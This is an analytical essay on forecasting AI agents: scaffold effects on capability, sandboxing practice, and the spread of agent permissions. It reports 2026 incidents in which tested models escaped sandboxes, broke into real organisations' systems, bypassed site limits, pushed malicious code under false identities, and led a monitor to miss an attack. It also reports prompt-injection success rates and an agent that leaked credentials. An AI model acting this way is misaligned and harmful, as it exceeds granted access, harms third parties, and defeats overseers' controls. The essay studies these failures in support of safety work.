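| 5 times | 9.3 months | 16.3 months |

The faster capability grows, the less time general progress takes to match a given gain from a scaffold. At the latest reported doubling time for METR's horizons, about 3.6 months, a scaffold that multiplies the horizon by 1.5 is equivalent to only about two months of progress. A forecaster who ignores an ordinary difference between scaffolds would therefore make a fairly small error.

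Most studies report gains in percentage points, which need an extra step. In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task that takes a person time t are e^a × t^−b. If a scaffold multiplies the odds by r for tasks of every length, it multiplies the time horizon by r^(1/b), and the shift is

(T/b) × log₂(r) months.

Raising the success rate from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5. If b is 1, the horizon also grows by a factor of 1.5. The UK AI Security Institute's improvement of nearly ten points would have roughly this effect if the success rate started at around 50%. The institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months or faster, so its two weeks of work would have matched up to about five months of progress.

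GPT-5.4's results in CORE-Agent and Codex would imply a much larger shift. It had 20 successes out of 39 with CORE-Agent and 37 with Codex, which multiplies the odds of success by almost 18. With b equal to 1 and a doubling time of four months, that is a shift of more than 16 months. The sample is small, but the shift would still be about five months if we took the top of the confidence interval for CORE-Agent and the bottom of the one for Codex. Anyone who dates a capability from tests with a single scaffold could be wrong by this much if that scaffold suits the model badly.

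A 1.5-fold gain from a scaffold may be detectable even when time horizons are very uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A scaffold that raised the horizon to four hours would leave it well inside that range. But according to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, most of the uncertainty comes from the set of tasks, which affects every model. Differences between models on the same tasks are therefore more reliable than the horizons themselves, and the same should be true of differences between scaffolds.

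Developers could use this arithmetic to set what Davidson and colleagues call a safety buffer. These researchers suggest starting protective measures below the capability level currently considered dangerous, because outsiders may later improve the model cheaply. If a four-hour horizon is considered dangerous, and better scaffolds might multiply the horizon by 1.5, the safeguards should start at two hours and 40 minutes.

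The formula fails when a model can't do the task at all without the tool, because finding g would require dividing by zero. Davidson and colleagues don't estimate a compute-equivalent gain in such cases. The date then depends on when the model becomes capable enough and when somebody provides the tool, whichever is later. If a model can plan a chemical synthesis by March but no laboratory connects it to a robot until the following January, the forecast should be January, and a better model in June would not change it.

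The formula can also mislead when the gain varies between tasks. If training compute doubled every six months, Toolformer's gain of 20 on factual questions would be equal to about 26 months of compute growth, but it would have no such gain on translation, so no single shift in timelines applies to a broad milestone such as replacing human researchers.

A forecaster could also count the same gain twice. If a historical trend comes from agents whose scaffolds improved over time, extending it already assumes further improvements. The formula should then cover only the difference between the scaffold in the forecast and the one expected from the trend.

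Finally, the gain from a scaffold may change as models improve. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months. A scaffold that doubles the horizon this year is then equivalent to four months of progress, but if it multiplies the horizon by only 1.25 next year, it is equivalent to about 1.3 months.

### Do newer models need less scaffolding?

Forecasts could stop specifying scaffolds if newer models needed less help from them. In the UK AI Security Institute's data on SWE-bench, another test of software repair, the best agents' lead over models with a minimal scaffold peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and then shrank. The institute can't tell whether the lead shrank because scaffolds had become less useful, models were running out of room to improve on the benchmark, or scaffold developers hadn't caught up with the latest models.

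Hu and colleagues give figures for a version of the same benchmark, with scores for three models in more elaborate harnesses and in the minimal one. The harness called "Tools" is the name of a leaderboard entry:

| Harness | Model | Score with minimal harness | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 12% |
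| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 16% |
| Tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 21% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 17% |

Stronger models gained fewer points from every harness. For SWE-agent and OpenHands, the share of failures they removed also fell by almost half, so having fewer failures left to fix doesn't explain the whole decline. For "Tools", that share hardly changed between the two Sonnet models.

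In Hu and colleagues' experiments, how much the harness helped depended on the task. They compared the minimal harness with OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's advantage fell from about six points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. On ProgramBench, which is more open-ended, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max gained 8.8 points there, about three times its gain on SWE-bench Pro.

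They offer two explanations. First, fixing a bug usually follows a fairly fixed routine and involves only a few files, whereas writing a program from scratch may take tens of thousands of lines. Second, developers may have trained their models specifically to fix bugs, in which case the models have learned what a scaffold would otherwise provide. If the second explanation is right, scaffolds should keep losing value on tasks that developers train for, but remain useful on unfamiliar ones.

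Other results are also mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. Starace predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold, but on the harder questions, Opus 4.7 gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than Anthropic's two smaller models did. However, Starace had turned off reasoning for all the models, which may have made them more dependent on a scaffold that plans for them. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Stronger models varied less between harnesses on one measure of success (correlation −0.73), but not on what appears to be a stricter measure (+0.16).

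It therefore seems too early to assume that the choice of scaffold doesn't matter. A forecaster can often assume a competent scaffold without naming it, but a developer deciding whether a model is below a dangerous threshold should try several, because a badly matched scaffold can hide an ability the model has.

Even if scaffolds stopped mattering, that would be a weak reason to stop specifying tools. A developer can train a model to make plans and check its work, but training can't give it tomorrow's exchange rates, a customer's password or a robot arm. Some tools resemble scaffolds, such as the file tools in Hu and colleagues' experiments, and a strong model with a command line could write such tools itself. But access to networks, accounts and equipment may become more valuable as models improve, because a stronger agent can do more with the same password.

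Forecasters could therefore say whether the system can run code, reach a network, use live accounts or control equipment, without listing every tool. A forecast for an agent "with any competent scaffold, able to run code but with no network connection" would still make sense after the scaffold had changed several times.

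## Whether limits on access hold: sandboxing in practice

A forecast for an agent "with no network connection" is only useful if the agent really has none. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents they were testing had acted outside the limits the testers intended. Most sandboxes probably work, but the few known cases are the best evidence so far on how far a forecaster can trust a stated level of access.

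### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox can restrict which files an agent reads or changes, which programs it can start or interfere with, which network destinations it can contact, and which credentials it can use. Its strength depends partly on how much the agent shares with the host computer. Willison (2026), summarising a guide by Luis Cardoso, distinguishes containers, which share the host's kernel (the core of its operating system), from microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. A flaw in a shared kernel can expose everything else on the computer, so a microVM is generally safer for running unchecked code.

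Companies usually combine isolation with other controls. Suppose the billing company wants its agent to install its own fixes. Isolation keeps the agent's commands inside one environment. A list of approved destinations lets it contact only the billing server and a documentation site. It logs in with a credential that covers only the billing program and expires after an hour. An engineer has to approve any action the company couldn't easily undo, such as deleting records.

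Isolating an agent doesn't limit what it does with the resources it is meant to access. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of an agent with access to a gym's booking system. The designers had limited which part of the system the agent could call, but not whose reservations it could act on.

A list of approved destinations has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which files left a user's workspace through an approved destination, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic now treats approval of a destination as permission for everything an agent can do there.

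Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. A thief can use a stolen one-hour credential for an hour at most, but someone who steals a 90-day credential at a random moment has 45 days to use it on average. A short lifetime doesn't stop the agent itself from misusing the credential before it expires.

### Defaults in coding agents

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote to a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

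The company then added a sandbox that lets the agent work inside the project folder without asking and blocks the network by default. This cut the number of prompts by 84%, so a user who used to see 50 a day would see eight. Other products strike the balance differently:

| Product | Files | Network | Role of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code at launch | Reads freely; asks before writing | Asks first | The main safeguard |
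| Claude Code with its sandbox | Reads freely; writes inside the project folder | Blocked by default | Mostly for actions outside the sandbox |
| Codex, as OpenAI runs it internally | Only the folders for the task | Restricted by default | For critical steps, such as changing live software |
| Claude Cowork, for general office work | Only the folder the user selects | Approved destinations only | Limits don't rely on the user's judgment |

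Anthropic gave Cowork the strictest isolation because its typical user can't tell whether a command is dangerous. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine and keeps the user's credentials outside it. But this isolation also prevents a company's security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, so the company's staff have to rely on logs they retrieve afterwards.

A developer can also train a model to refuse dangerous actions, or use a second model to screen them, but these defences only make a bad outcome less likely. Anthropic's screening system for Claude Code misses about 17% of overeager actions. In a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. After 100 attempts, the attacker's success rate was 5–6%.

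Training helps least when the harmful request appears to come from the user. In an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious task, and the agent sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network destinations would have stopped the leak.

### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, collected practices like these in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026). The paper divides an agent into the model, the controls around it, the harness and the tools. It calls a control deterministic if it enforces a fixed rule, such as blocking network access, and probabilistic if it only makes an attack less likely to succeed. The Forum recommends using both, but advises developers not to rely on detecting attacks.

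Its main principle is to give an agent only the access its task requires. It also discusses a rule for agents that attackers might target. An agent is especially dangerous if it can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world, so for higher-risk uses the deployer can remove at least one of the three.

The email agent in Stix and colleagues' example has all three, because it reads a private inbox, receives messages from strangers and can write to anyone. Their analysis left out deliberate attacks, some of which this rule addresses. For example, the user could restrict the agent to messages from trusted senders, or let it write only to approved recipients.

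The Frontier Model Forum leaves several problems unsolved. Ideally, an agent would get each permission just before it needs it and lose it right after, but this is awkward for daily tasks. People who click through approval prompts may provide only an illusion of oversight. When many agents work in parallel and influence each other, nobody can realistically review every output.

The Forum considers models and harnesses hard to predict, but it considers the execution environment well suited to conventional security. Seven weeks after it published the brief, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped such an environment.

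### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran an internal test to measure how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. It reduced their safeguards so that they would show their full ability, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

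Reports differ on how many services were affected. At the end of July, Alspach (2026) gave a total of four in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models had hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

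OpenAI had an early warning in late May, when it saw models leaving their sandbox, but it let the evaluation run (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Hugging Face announced the attack about seven weeks later, on July 16. This case suggests that the earlier calculation of unprotected time should also include the delay between noticing a problem and deciding to act on it.

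OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company had changed by mid-August. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It now required stronger isolation for work that runs model-written code, and it had added network controls meant to ensure that compromising one program would not be enough to give a model internet access.

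OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

By November the limits were tighter still. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers research, use inside the company and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that publication, OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

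### Anthropic's reviews

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the models obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

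That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. It counts seven runs across the four incidents, or about one in 20,000 of the runs in the original review. That rate is a poor guide to how often an agent will misuse an open connection, because most of those runs may not have had one. It is more informative that the first incident happened about six months before Anthropic began looking, and that neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

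Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found transcripts suggesting internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company halted internal tests briefly and also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. Anthropic has since set security requirements for partners that test such models without the usual safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work.

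In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a further review, which found four kinds of unintended action by Claude: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, obtaining data that should have required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases significantly less severe than the earlier ones. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

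### The UK test: 10 of 122 runs

To compare two simulated networks, AISI had agents based on seven models attack them. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the agent from succeeding.

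The agents used their internet connection in ways that exceeded their permission, though AISI had never spelled out what was permitted. This was not a sandbox escape, because they were supposed to have the connection and didn't try to break into AISI's other systems.

The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That implies problems in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These figures don't show how often the same models would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also misconfigured some of the tasks, which led agents to believe there was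 no permitted solution, although some agents misbehaved even when they had the right instructions.

The activity began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on July 28. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitors that can block an action during a test. Its staff must also justify granting internet access instead of doing so by default.

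### Intended access and actual access

The cases have different causes:

| Test | Access the testers intended | What the agents did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber test | No internet | Reached the internet and several organisations' systems | Isolation |
| Anthropic's cyber tests | No internet | Used an open connection to enter real systems | Configuration |
| Anthropic's wider review | Live websites, with some restrictions | Exceeded the restrictions on some sites | Limits on permissions |
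| AISI's cyber test | Internet, to download tools | Targeted real people and organisations | An unstated limit on use |

A forecaster therefore has to ask whether anyone checked that a restriction was in place, and whether the agent kept to it. Testers at both OpenAI and Anthropic intended their agents to have no internet access, but the agents could reach the internet. Their reachable capability was much greater than the testers believed.

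The gap between intended and actual access may grow as models improve. Anthropic has observed that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. But nobody has measured whether the gap is growing. Companies now run more tests, let agents work for longer and search harder for incidents, so reports would probably have increased even if the risk per run had stayed the same.

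One way to separate the causes is to write the chance that an agent exceeds its intended access as

t × [m × f + (1 − m) × s].

Here t is the chance the agent will act outside its limits if it can, m is the chance somebody has left a way out by mistake, f is the chance the agent finds it, and s is the chance the agent gets past a limit that is set up as intended. Greater capability probably raises f and s. Careful security work lowers m, and better-designed limits lower s.

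Suppose t is 0.3, m is 0.05 and f is 0.5. If s is only 0.001, the total is about 0.8%, and checking configurations well enough to eliminate mistakes would reduce it to 0.03%. If a stronger model raises s to 0.1, the total is 3.6%, and the same checks would reduce it only to 3%, a drop of about a sixth.

### Ordinary security failures?

Some security specialists think the incidents reveal little about AI. Marius Horatau, a security engineer, sees the OpenAI case as an operational security failure, not evidence of a new AI capability. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), he argues that OpenAI put a model trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities into a sandbox not designed for hostile code. Engineers have dealt with leaky sandboxes for more than 30 years, and they now assume that any sandbox will eventually fail, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the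 damage.

Anthropic's incidents fit this view better than OpenAI's. The models already had an internet connection and used basic techniques once online. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure. It still thinks they wouldn't have happened if the tests had been offline as planned.

But both companies now consider this explanation incomplete. After studying the transcripts more closely, Anthropic concluded in September that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the breach mainly as a security issue, but later understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The OpenAI case also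 involved working controls, not just a connection that somebody forgot to close. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

Even if Horatau is right, a forecaster can't assume that access limits hold. OpenAI and Anthropic have more expertise in AI agents than most of their customers, yet both made mistakes that went uncorrected for weeks or months. The disagreement matters more for deciding what developers should do next. Better checks should make access conditions trustworthy if poor configuration is the main cause of failures, but if capability matters more, developers will have to keep strengthening the same limits as models improve.

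Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is among the more worried outside observers. Green (2026) describes the essay *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments, but criticises OpenAI's security team for responding slowly and thinks that the known events "may be just the tip of the iceberg". One reason is that outside investigators keep finding traces of agent activity on public websites. Another is that incidents continued after weeks of tightening security. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had contacted an outside chatbot. This suggests that one round of repairs is not enough, although OpenAI was still moving work to its new environments in August and may not have finished.

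Green also worries about agents influencing each other. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions that changed what other agents did. Personal agents connected through email and shared documents could do the same, which Green thinks would supply "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs" (a worm is a malicious program that spreads by itself). Green acknowledges that nobody has seen such an attack outside research. But if the worry is justified, testing one agent in one sandbox won't show what a group of connected agents can reach.

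Stronger isolation is available, but it has drawbacks. Experts interviewed by Alspach suggest that the most capable models may need test environments completely cut off from outside networks. OpenAI reports that its new security standards have already caused great expense and delay. Offline tests may also reveal less about what a model can do. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. A developer that tests a model offline and then releases it to customers who connect it to the web has to estimate how that access changes what the model can do.

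### The tendency to respect limits

Two models with the same capability and access can behave differently. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In the formula above, reducing t from 0.8 to 0.3 would cut the risk by more than 60% without any change to the sandbox. If models' tendency to respect limits improves fast enough with training, greater capability doesn't have to mean more breaches.

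In another of Anthropic's incidents, a model about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, which shows that a single run can make a model look considerably safer than it is.

A model's tendency to respect limits can also affect whether its developer continues training it. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold in August partly to gather more evidence of alignment, and it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company was also testing its safeguards during the delay, so it is unclear how much weight it gave to the model's tendencies alone.

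In September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines in its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* include investigations of misalignment incidents, as well as technical safeguards and operational practices. A sandbox condition supported by this kind of evidence would be more credible than one based on network settings alone.

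Tendencies are hard to test, however. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Their 30% rate could overstate how often they would act this way against real targets, but Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings simulated while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic's pre-release checks hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

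## How quickly people give AI systems more access

Even a fully effective limit on an AI system's access stops protecting people once someone lifts it. Forecasting access is therefore worthwhile only if access stays narrow for a long time or widens much faster in some places than in others.

Most of the usable data concern coding agents, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells one.

### Approvals in coding agents

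Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's API, which other companies use to build on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

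Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily, but selection could explain part of it. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study was published in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run on its own.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that these users still supervise the agent, but do it by watching and stepping in. That works for a bad file edit, which they can undo, but not for an email that has already been sent.

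Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so growing trust and changes to the product probably contributed. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic thinks its models could already handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, people could loosen the limits on them considerably without waiting for a better model.

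Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users now approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* also quotes. Users who approve some commands in advance no longer see prompts for them, which changes the mix of prompts that remain, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean people became less careful. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

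Many people avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

These figures don't show what the agents could access. Somebody who turns off the prompts may be running the agent in a sandbox, where doing so is fairly safe. Even so, a developer releasing a coding agent should assume that somebody will let it run commands unsupervised from the first day.

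### Replacing human approval

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action, blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment, and allows the rest. Anthropic had announced the change seven days earlier, so a developer whose safeguards depended on users approving each action would have had that long to replace them.

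The change may nevertheless have made the typical session safer. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks, and replaced the command in one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than usual.

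Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of this gap.

The share of actions that go ahead with no effective check, by a person or by software, is a more useful measure than human approvals alone. A forecaster who tracked only human approvals would have recorded a large loss of oversight in August.

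### Tools that read and tools that act

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. Developers package the tools in small programs called servers, many of which anyone can download. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers and used a language model to sort them by what they let an agent do:

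| Type of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Work through a research question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency, click a mouse | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%.

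This is good evidence that developers increasingly want agents that can change things, but it doesn't measure what agents did. Downloads measure installations, not use, and Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers. The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has 15 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages, one download adds 15 to the action total even if the agent only reads pages. "Action" includes editing a file on the user's computer, which is usually harmless.

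The growth in total use matters more than the change in the mix of tools. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so installations of action tools would have grown more than a hundredfold even if their share had stayed the same. The number of servers that can make payments also rose about 34-fold over those 13 months, from 47 to 1,578. The total number of public tools grew 36-fold, so payments probably didn't become a larger part of what developers build.

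General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. These tools make permissions harder to set. A company can block a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, but a tool that controls a browser can also book a train or download malware, and blocking it would stop all three.

Installing a tool can also give an AI system more access than anyone intended. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on agents that employees run without their company's approval, notes that a server on someone's own computer runs with that person's account permissions. An employee who can delete customer records may therefore give an agent the same power.

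Public tools may give some warning of wider use. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, about four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. This is a single example, and the warning could disappear if agents start building tools as they need them. The share of new servers that showed signs of being written with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

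### What deployed agents may do

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They rated autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. They also looked for eight facts about the safety of each agent:

| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Safety facts with no public information |
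|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Levels 1–3, higher in some modes | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4–5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1–2 while staff design them, often 3–5 in operation | 66% |

Agents with the same affordance can have very different permissions. ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet both operate websites, but ChatGPT Agent asks the user before sensitive steps such as paying, while Comet works on its own once it has instructions. Staff often decide in advance whether a business agent needs approval. HubSpot's agents require it by default, but a company can set one to start whenever the company's data change and act without human involvement.

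Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation for only nine of the 30 agents. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that act autonomously had none. Companies disclosed no internal safety results for 25. The researchers relied on public information and didn't test the agents, so some undocumented safeguards may exist, but a customer or regulator couldn't count on them.

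The index doesn't show whether access is widening. The previous edition, for 2024, used different criteria for including agents and recorded different facts about them, so a difference between the two editions could come from the change in method.

### Access in high-stakes settings

Stix and colleagues identify AI companies' own research systems as one of several high-stakes settings, and agents there already have considerable access. Auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to end processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, when somebody asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to grant a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both attempts, which Anthropic reports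 as successes. The attempts also show that Anthropic's agents had enough access to try these actions, and that an agent can try to widen access without any plan to do so.

Anthropic was restricting access in other ways at the same time. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had concluded by early April that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Its agents now needed fewer human approvals but had fewer ways to connect to outside systems. A forecast that measured access on a single scale would miss one of those changes.

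There is much less evidence about critical infrastructure. Stein found few official tools for high-stakes work. Public tools existed for managing medication and navigating drones, but the medical ones mostly did lower-stakes jobs such as processing images, and did not authorise prescriptions. An electricity company that let an agent operate its switches would probably build the connection privately, so it wouldn't appear in these data.

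Agents are also starting to control laboratory equipment. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes one with more than 40 tools for running experiments. The agent can use read-only tools freely but needs the user's approval to change anything. The demonstrations used simulated laboratories. Anthropic is previewing a standard for agents that operate physical devices, initially with research labs and advanced manufacturers. If it spreads as MCP did, connecting an agent to a machine could become much easier.

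The best-known military case is Maven, a system made by Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said a human makes the final decision. Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The public record therefore shows that AI has supported targeting on a large scale, but not that an AI system has had permission to strike by itself.

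### Pressures in both directions

Approval prompts take time and, if the testers were typical, catch few dangerous commands. Suppose a programmer sees 50 prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each. Over 240 working days that comes to about 33 hours, or $3,300 at $100 an hour. If the programmer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, the prompts save money only if all such commands together would otherwise cause more than about $24,000 of damage a year. Many programmers would reasonably expect less damage than that.

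Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Agents also add to the pressure to grant more access. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of those stops were to ask for missing credentials or access, and the easiest way to get it working again is to grant the request.

Competition also encourages companies to give AI systems more access. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). More productive teams may have adopted it first, but a manager who sees that figure will find it hard to insist on manual approval. Stix and colleagues expect such pressures to eventually lead to a state of vulnerability.

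A company that is liable for its agent's mistakes has a reason to restrict the agent, but responsibility is often divided. Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling tools for building agents generally let their customers choose the safeguards, even though those customers can't inspect the underlying model. Other companies can object to what an agent does on their sites. Amazon, for example, threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent.

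An insurer could charge a company less for keeping its agents in a sandbox, or refuse to cover agents that hold live credentials. This could strongly influence how much access companies give, because they would pay for wide access every year and not only after an accident. None of the usage studies measures whether insurance or liability has changed what companies allow.

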